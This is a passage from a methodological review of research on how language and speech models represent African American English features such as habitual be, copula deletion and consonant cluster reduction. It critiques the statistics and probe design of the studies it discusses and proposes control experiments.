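*v* = *p*₁*u*₁ + *p*₂*u*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*u*ₙ,

where *p* is the share of pairs with a given feature and *u* is how far that feature moves the activations. Dunlap and McCoy, in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, detected habitual be in 44 of every 10,000 sentences from the Twitter corpus that supplied these tweets. If half the tweets had casual spellings, and these moved the activations as far as habitual be does, spelling would contribute more than a hundred times as much to *v*. Steering with *v* could work perfectly in a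 model that had never learned habitual be. It could also make a model produce more habitual be's merely by making the text more like AAE in general.

Wu and colleagues also found that the preference for mainstream continuations was strongest in sentences with AAE constructions such as "ain't nobody" and weaker in those with markers such as habitual be. But the groups contained different sentences with different vocabulary, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either construction.

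To test a single feature, such as habitual be, the researcher needs a direction derived from minimal pairs like those described earlier. Subtracting that direction's component along the whole-dialect direction removes much of what the feature shares with AAE in general. If steering with the remainder changes how the model continues "Sue be at the grocery store" but not how often it produces "ain't" or drops the copula, the effect is specific enough to attribute to habitual be.

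### Models that detect more than they produce

Researchers can't change the activations of commercial models, but they can compare the features the models recognise with those they write. De Timmerman and colleagues made this comparison using the same 100 interview segments for both tasks. The detection scores below are macro F1, the unweighted average of F1 over five features. Each model was tested with instructions it had written for itself.

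| System | Detection: macro F1 | Continuations with at least one feature |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning | 0.91 | 5.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning | 0.69 | 7.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.65 | 7.5% |
| The people in the interviews | – | 14% |

The best detector, with a recall of 0.98 and a precision of 0.85, clearly beat the fine-tuned detector from Masis and colleagues, which scored 0.73. Precision was lowest for the missing "-s" in sentences such as "when he come down here". With the researchers' prompt and no reasoning, Gemini found 13 of the 14 segments that had it and wrongly flagged 46 others, a precision of 0.22. With reasoning and its own instructions, it found all 14 and wrongly flagged three others.

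The words the models quoted give some evidence of what the models were responding to. When the best set-up correctly detected habitual be or multiple negation, its quotation always came from a turn where the linguist had marked the feature. This fell to 92% for copula deletion, and to 59% for GPT-4.1 mini with its own instructions. In the remaining cases, the model gave the right answer but quoted the wrong turn. These figures are generous, because any quotation from the right turn counted as correct, whichever words it contained. The models rarely invented evidence for their false alarms. Only about 4% of those quotations failed to match the transcript, and most of these were loose versions of what someone had said.

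For the second task, each model read the same five turns and wrote the next one. The prompt described the text as a recorded conversation, named the next speaker and summarised what that person should say, without mentioning dialect. Each model wrote 50 continuations per segment, 5,000 in all. The researchers then ran the detector from Masis and colleagues on these continuations and on the 100 turns the people actually spoke.

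Gemini with reasoning was the best at detecting the features but produced them least often. This shows that recognising a feature on request doesn't lead a model to use it unprompted. It gives little support for a general trade-off between detection and use, because there were only three set-ups and two of them used the same model. The human figure is also imprecise, since 14 positive turns out of 100 give an exact 95% interval of about 8% to 22%.

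The 5,000 continuations provide less evidence than 5,000 independent samples would, because continuations of the same segment shared most of their word sequences. Gemini with reasoning produced no detectable feature in 63 of the 100 segments, while in a few segments nearly all 50 continuations contained one. The summaries were written in mainstream English, which may also have made the models more likely to use it. The experiment can't show whether the models underuse habitual be, because it was almost absent from the human turns too.

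Dunlap and McCoy asked for AAE explicitly. They had three smaller models from 2024 write interviews and tweets, and used a rule-based program to count features per 10,000 sentences. For habitual be, the counts were:

| Text | People | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 29.7 | 4.9 | 13.5 | 11.4 |
| Tweets | 44.1 | 35.8 | 4.3 | 87.9 |

GPT-4o mini used habitual be less than half as often as people did in interviews, but twice as often in tweets. How often a model produces a feature therefore depends heavily on the kind of text it is writing, and is a poor measure of whether it has learned the grammar. The counts are also uncertain. The program that made them labelled about 99% of a small test set correctly, but at the rate it found in the interviews, always answering "absent" would be right 99.7% of the time.

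Where a model uses a feature is more informative than how often it does. Dunlap and McCoy listed the ten subjects that people most often combined with each feature and looked for the same combinations in the models' text. In the interviews, none of the models used habitual be with "everybody" or "people". This could mean they have learned a few fixed phrases, such as "I be", instead of a general pattern. But people used habitual be with "everybody" at a rate of 0.6%. At that rate, we would expect about two examples from a model that wrote "everybody" 300 times, so finding none would not be surprising. Asking the models to complete many sentences that begin with "everybody" would be a fairer test.

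### Errors in speech recognition

A speech recogniser's errors are also part of its behaviour. If it relies on mainstream grammar, it should make more errors when a speaker drops a copula. Mojarad and Tang tested this in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, using five systems on speech from CORAAL. They studied dropped copulas and consonant cluster reduction, in which a speaker pronounces "test" as "tes'". Their main measure was the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken.

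In utterances without a relevant consonant cluster, the error rate was 9.7 to 13.6 points higher when the copula was dropped. Cluster reduction mostly affected the transcription of the reduced word itself. The odds of an exact transcription were 1.2 to 2.2 times as high for full pronunciations as for reduced ones. The error rate for the whole utterance rose by at most about three points, and for four of the five systems this increase was not reliable once each utterance was counted only once. When the two features occurred together, their effects added up, with no sign that either made the other's effect worse.

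Systems that made fewer errors overall did not handle dropped copulas better. The larger version of wav2vec 2.0, a speech recogniser trained mostly on unlabelled speech, had an overall error rate of 42.1%, compared with 47.9% for the smaller version. But dropped copulas raised the error rate by 13.0 points for the larger version and 11.1 points for the smaller one.

These results are consistent with the systems not having learned copula deletion, but they don't establish it. The utterances with and without a copula were different sentences, and those with a dropped copula may also have had other AAE features. The error rate also doesn't show where the mistakes were. If a system transcribes "she happy" as "she is happy", that is one error in two words, and the added "is" is direct evidence of a bias toward mainstream grammar. If it gets "happy" wrong instead, the error rate is the same, but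 the mistake may have nothing to do with the copula. Counting inserted copulas would distinguish these cases. The results for cluster reduction need more caution because a program labelled the pronunciations, and it agreed with two human coders on only 64% and 41% of the words they checked.

### Whether alignment training hides the feature

A model that rarely produces a dialect feature may still represent it. Developers train chat models to give responses that people, or reward models standing in for people, rate highly. Dunlap and McCoy suggest that this training may suppress AAE features because it discourages language that seems improper. De Timmerman and colleagues point to a 2025 study by Mire and colleagues, which found that reward models prefer responses in mainstream English even when the prompt is in AAE. Neither group tested whether this training explains their own results.

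The reply is right that low production is weak evidence against representation. Switching on reasoning lowered Gemini's use of AAE features from 7.1% to 5.0% of continuations, although the model had learned the same things in both cases. Adding a steering vector made models choose AAE more often without any retraining, which also fits the reply. But it fits equally well with the models having favoured mainstream English before any alignment training, because it was far more common in the text they learned from. Wu and colleagues tested only models that had already had alignment training, so their results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

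Comparing a model before and after alignment training would be more decisive. Researchers could give both versions the same AAE conversations and measure the probability each assigns to habitual "be" where a speaker used it. They could also test whether each version prefers "every Saturday" after "Sue be at the grocery store", and whether removing the feature's direction weakens that preference. If alignment training only suppresses production, the probability of habitual "be" should fall, while the preference and the effect of removing the direction stay the same. If all three are already weak before alignment training, suppression can't be the explanation, however accurately a probe decodes the feature.

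## Judging a published probe of consonant cluster reduction

Consonant cluster reduction, which turns "test" into "tes" and "kind" into "kin", is widespread in African American English and also occurs in other varieties. Mojarad and Tang measured its effect on speech recognition in *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English* (2025). In a follow-up probing study of two speech models in June 2026, they asked whether the models treat "tes" simply as a word with no final "t", or as a form of "test" that still carries traces of the missing sound. They concluded that the traces are there. Their controls rule out several errors, but the probe in their most striking experiment may still have merely recognised the words.

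### The recordings and the labels

The two models are wav2vec 2.0 base and Whisper small, which OpenAI trained on transcribed speech. Each turns a recording into a series of vectors, one for every 20 milliseconds, and updates them at each layer. The researchers took 6,760 tokens (spoken instances of words) from CORAAL interviews. The words were short, had no suffixes such as the past-tense "-ed", and ended in one of seven two-consonant clusters. The probe had a hidden layer of 200 units, and the researchers tested it with four-fold cross-validation, split by speaker.

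In their 2025 paper, Mojarad and Tang took the labels "reduced" and "full" from a forced aligner, a program that matches a transcript to a recording and finds when each sound occurs. They gave the aligner two pronunciations of each word, such as "accept" with and without its final "t", and it chose the better match. They didn't have time to compare its choices with human judgements. In their later study of recognition errors, a program's labels for this feature matched a human coder's on at most 64% of words.

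Other research on aligners is more encouraging, but only partly relevant. Kendall, Vaughn and colleagues (2021), in *Considering Performance in the Automated and Manual Coding of Sociolinguistic Variables*, found aligner labels promising on CORAAL for telling "talking" from "talkin'", but not for clusters. Bailey, in *Automatic Detection of Sociolinguistic Variation Using Forced Alignment*, tested a different aligner on dropped "t" and "d". Its accuracy was about the same as the rate of agreement between human transcribers, but it dropped in fast speech, while human agreement did not.

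### Telling reduced words from full ones

In the first experiment, the probe labeled each token as reduced or full. It was right about 70% to 80% of the time for both models, compared with 50% for guessing.

The researchers also made all seven clusters equally common, which cut the data from 6,698 tokens to 676. Accuracy fell substantially and varied more between folds. They blamed the loss of training data and used only the larger set after that. That explanation is plausible, but rebalancing changed the mix of clusters as well as the number of tokens. If some clusters are reduced more often than others in the larger set, a probe can raise its accuracy by recognising the cluster. Training on 676 tokens drawn at random from the larger set, with the original mix, would show how much of the drop comes from size alone.

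Results for the rare clusters are too noisy to interpret individually. With 90 tokens of /mp/, as in "jump", a test fold has about 22, and one error changes the accuracy by more than four points. The standard deviation across folds was 13.4 points for wav2vec 2.0 and 11.8 for Whisper, and chance alone would produce about nine. The researchers argued that the ranking of clusters, with /st/ ahead of /nt/ and /nd/, matches how readily speakers reduce them. They attributed some of the mismatches among rare clusters to scarce data, but if so, the rare clusters that match aren't good evidence either. Probe accuracy also measures how easily a dropped sound can be detected, which is different from how often speakers drop it.

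The aligner's labeling errors affect what the probe's 70% to 80% accuracy means. If the aligner's labels agreed with a careful listener's on 64% of these tokens, a probe that matched the listener perfectly would score only 64%. A higher score would mean that the probe had learned some of the aligner's errors, perhaps a tendency to label fast speech as reduced. The 64% comes from a different sample, so this calculation gives a reason to check the labels but doesn't estimate their accuracy.

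The probe could also be using the next word as a cue. Speakers drop the final sound more often before a consonant ("first place") than before a vowel ("first area"). If they did so 70% of the time before consonants and 30% before vowels, with equal numbers of each, a probe that detected only whether the next word begins with a consonant or a vowel would be 70% accurate. The activations may well contain that information. Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces*, found that a single vector from the middle of a sound also encodes properties of the sounds before and after it. However, they used larger models than the probing study, and the evidence for wav2vec 2.0 was weak in one of their tests. Comparing reduced and full tokens of the same word before the same kind of sound would remove this cue.

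### The probe on the first consonant

The researchers then trained probes on the first consonant alone, such as the "n" in "went", to see whether it carried information about the "t". Accuracy was high and rose as they included more of the consonant, from the first quarter to half, three quarters and all of it. They concluded that the first consonant preserves cues to the missing one.

The result doesn't quite show that reduced words keep a trace of the missing "t". The probe separated an "n" with no "t" after it from an "n" with a pronounced "t" after it. It could do this even if the "t" affected the "n" only in full words. A reduced word that preserved more of the cues to the "t" would be harder to tell from a full one.

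Leaving out the vectors for the "t" also doesn't remove all information about it if the model processed the whole word, because the model's layers mix information from neighbouring sounds. The aligner sets where the "n" ends, and it may place that boundary differently when it has marked the "t" as absent, so the selected stretch of sound could itself reveal the label.

### Recovering the missing consonant

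In the second experiment, the researchers took words ending in /nt/ and /nd/, such as "went" and "kind", and trained a probe to tell the two clusters apart. When speakers reduce these words, both kinds end in "n", but the probe trained on reduced words still reached 93.5% accuracy with wav2vec 2.0 and 95% with Whisper. Probes trained on full words, or on only the "n" of full words, did about equally well, with the best scores all between 93% and 96%.

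The researchers inferred that both models represent a reduced word as a systematic variant of the full one. They also used this to explain the lower scores in the first experiment, because a probe will have trouble separating "wen" from "went" if the two stay close in the activations.

This reading is reasonable, because English vowels are usually shorter before "t" than before "d", and a speaker who drops the consonant may keep the difference in length. Speech models can use such traces. Gessinger, Shams and Carson-Berndsen (2025), in *Under the Hood*, replaced a consonant with silence and trained probes to identify what was missing. The odds of identifying where in the mouth the consonant is made were higher when the silence left the edges of the neighbouring sounds intact than when it covered them, by a factor of about 4.1 for wav2vec 2.0 and 2.6 for Whisper. However, their speaker had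 pronounced every consonant before the researchers cut it out, while a speaker who drops a "t" may never begin to make one.

*Perception of Phonological Assimilation by Neural Speech Recognition Models* (2024) provides evidence for a similar inference. When a speaker pronounces "clean pan" as "cleam pan", the vectors in the early layers of wav2vec 2.0 reflect the "m" in the recording, and those in the final layers reflect the intended "n".

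The study also has good controls. The researchers tested the probe on new speakers, so it couldn't succeed by recognising voices. The classes were balanced, which makes 50% the right baseline. The researchers also capped the number of tokens per word, which kept a few very common words from dominating the data. When they shuffled the labels, accuracy fell to between 46% and 53%, so the scores don't come from a fault in the splits or the evaluation.

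### Why recognising the word would be enough

"Went" ends in /nt/ however a speaker pronounces it, so in the second experiment the word fixes the label. A probe that can identify "went" from the activations can give the right answer even when the recording contains no trace of a "t". In the first experiment, the same word can occur in both classes, so recognising it helps only to the extent that some words are reduced more often than others.

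This explanation is an inference from the design, and the published results neither confirm it nor rule it out. The researchers report no split by word, so the probe could learn "went" from some speakers and be tested on it with others. The cap doesn't prevent this, since a word capped at 40 tokens would still have about 30 in each training set. Shuffling the labels doesn't test for it either, because shuffling gives "went" both labels.

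The probe would not need to recognise every word to reach the published scores. If it recognises a share *r* of the tokens and guesses the rest, its accuracy is

*r* + (1 − *r*)/2,

which equals 94% when *r* is 0.88. Huo and Dunbar (2026), in *Do speech foundation models really learn words?*, give an idea of whether that is realistic. They trained linear probes on single vectors from wav2vec 2.0 base and identified the word, out of more than 8,000, with somewhat over 90% accuracy in layers 7 and 8. They then subtracted the average vector for each sequence of three sounds. Accuracy fell for words of three to six sounds but stayed well above the baseline, so the vectors identify words partly independently of the sounds nearby.

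Their figure may be too high for interview speech. Huo and Dunbar used audiobook recordings, and they don't report keeping all the vectors from one spoken word in the same fold, so the training and test data may have contained nearly identical vectors. Recognisers built on wav2vec 2.0 also make many errors on CORAAL. On the other hand, sorting a limited set of short words into two groups is much easier than choosing among 8,000.

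The "n" comes late in "went", which slightly favours the researchers' reading. Pasad, Chien and colleagues (*What Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Know About Words?*, 2023) found that information about word identity is strongest near the middle of a word and weaker at its edges. But they also found that the third quarter of a word was as informative as the whole word, so the "n" could still identify the word.

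The second experiment's scores peaked around layer 9 of wav2vec 2.0, where earlier studies had found the most phonetic detail. But Pasad, Shi and Livescu (2022), in *Comparative layer-wise analysis of self-supervised speech models*, found that information about sounds and words both peaks in this model's intermediate layers, so the location of the peak doesn't show which of the two the probe relied on.

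Word recognition would explain the similar scores for reduced and full words at least as well as the researchers' explanation does. A probe that relied on the "t" or "d" should do better when the speaker pronounces it, while a probe that recognises the word can do equally well either way. But all the scores were above 90%, which left little room for a difference to appear.

Word recognition could also partly explain why scores are so much higher in the second experiment than in the first, since knowing the word gives the complete answer in the second and only a hint in the first. The second experiment's labels are also more reliable. A word's dictionary form establishes whether it ends in /nt/ or /nd/, but the label for whether a speaker dropped the last sound is an automatic estimate by the aligner. The gap in scores therefore doesn't show that the models treat reduction as a matter of degree.

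The word "restoration" also implies that the speaker had a final consonant to lose. *phonology of aae* (2024), an online copy of a chapter by Lisa Green, describes a rival account in which AAE derives from African languages and, like them, has no final clusters. On that account, "tes" is the word's full form. A probe could still match it with "test" by recognising the word, but that would provide little evidence about a missing "t". CORAAL speakers pronounce some of these clusters, so the account can't cover every token.

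### Tests that would decide between the readings

Researchers could run the first two tests below on the existing recordings, because CORAAL's transcripts identify each word.

| Test | Expected if the probe recognises words | Expected if reduced words keep a trace of the consonant |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out words, matched for vowel | near 50% | well above 50% |
| Arbitrary label for each word | close to the real score | well below the real score |
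| Invented words with the last sound dropped | near 50% | well above 50% |
| Only tokens in which listeners hear no "t" or "d" | little change | little change |

The test words and speakers should be absent from the training data, and the /nt/ and /nd/ words in both sets should have matching vowels. If "find" and "mind" are in the training data, a probe can label "kind" correctly from its vowel, which rarely comes before /nt/ in English ("pint" is an exception). Pairs such as "sent" and "send" or "spent" and "spend" avoid this problem if both members are held out together. The models should process each word cut from its sentence, because the context in "I sen' it yesterday" shows that the speaker meant "sent".

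An experiment on brain recordings of imagined speech shows why the matching matters. In *Cross-subject decoding of imagined speech from scalp EEG* (2026), researchers trained decoders on some prompts and tested them on others. Only the vowel in "tea" seemed detectable in new prompts, with a score of 0.588 where chance is 0.5. But every prompt with that vowel was a single sound or syllable, while most of the others were whole words. When the researchers removed the words, the score fell to 0.512. Brain recordings are far noisier than a speech model's activations, so this failure doesn't predict how a probe of a speech model would perform, but unmatched vowels could produce the same kind of false success.

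High accuracy on matched, held-out words would be strong evidence that the probe hasn't just learned a list of words, but it wouldn't prove that the speaker left a trace of the "t" in a word like "sent". A model might recognise the word from its context or from other details of the recording, then encode the "t" that the word normally has. It would then be restoring the "t" from its knowledge of words rather than from a trace in the sound.

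Hewitt and Liang's control task can be adapted by giving each cluster-final word an arbitrary label. The researcher puts half the /nt/ words and half the /nd/ words in group A and the rest in group B, keeps the groups the same for all speakers, and trains the probe to tell A from B. Knowing the cluster doesn't help with this task. A score of 90% would mean that recognising words could account for nearly all of the published result, while 60% would make that explanation much less likely.

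Both models produce vectors of 768 numbers, so the probe's hidden layer of 200 units has about 154,000 weights, roughly thirty for every training token in the first experiment. Hewitt and Liang judged probes with hundreds of hidden units to be larger than necessary, even when trained on far more data. Repeating both tasks with a linear probe would show whether the extra capacity matters, though a linear probe may also be able to sort a short list of common words.

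AAE speakers could learn invented words such as "vont" and "vond" and use them in sentences where they would naturally drop the last sound. The models have no stored word to recognise, so a probe trained on real words could tell "vont" from "vond" only from the recording. Researchers would again need to cut the words out of their sentences. If the probe succeeded, that would be the best evidence for a trace of the dropped sound in the speech itself. If it failed on invented words but succeeded on held-out real words, that would suggest that the models restore the sound from their knowledge of the word.

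This test could follow the design of Gessinger and colleagues, who compared 30 real words with 30 invented ones. With wav2vec 2.0, the odds of identifying where a consonant is made were 1.8 times as high in real words. Whisper showed no reliable difference, so the two models may need to be judged separately. Neither model showed a difference for voicing, which distinguishes "d" from "t". But the study tested only voiced consonants, so this result is a poor guide to how the models would handle "vont" and "vond".

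Two trained listeners should label a sample of tokens without seeing the aligner's labels. Scoring the first experiment's probe against the listeners' labels would show whether it detects reduction or reproduces the aligner's output.

The check matters for the second experiment because some words labelled "reduced" may contain an audible "t" or "d". Such words are unlikely to explain the whole result. Even if a third of the "reduced" words contained one of these sounds, a probe that used only those sounds and guessed on the rest would score about 67%, far below 93%. If accuracy stayed high on tokens in which neither listener heard a final consonant, that would rule out mislabelling, but the probe might still be recognising the words.
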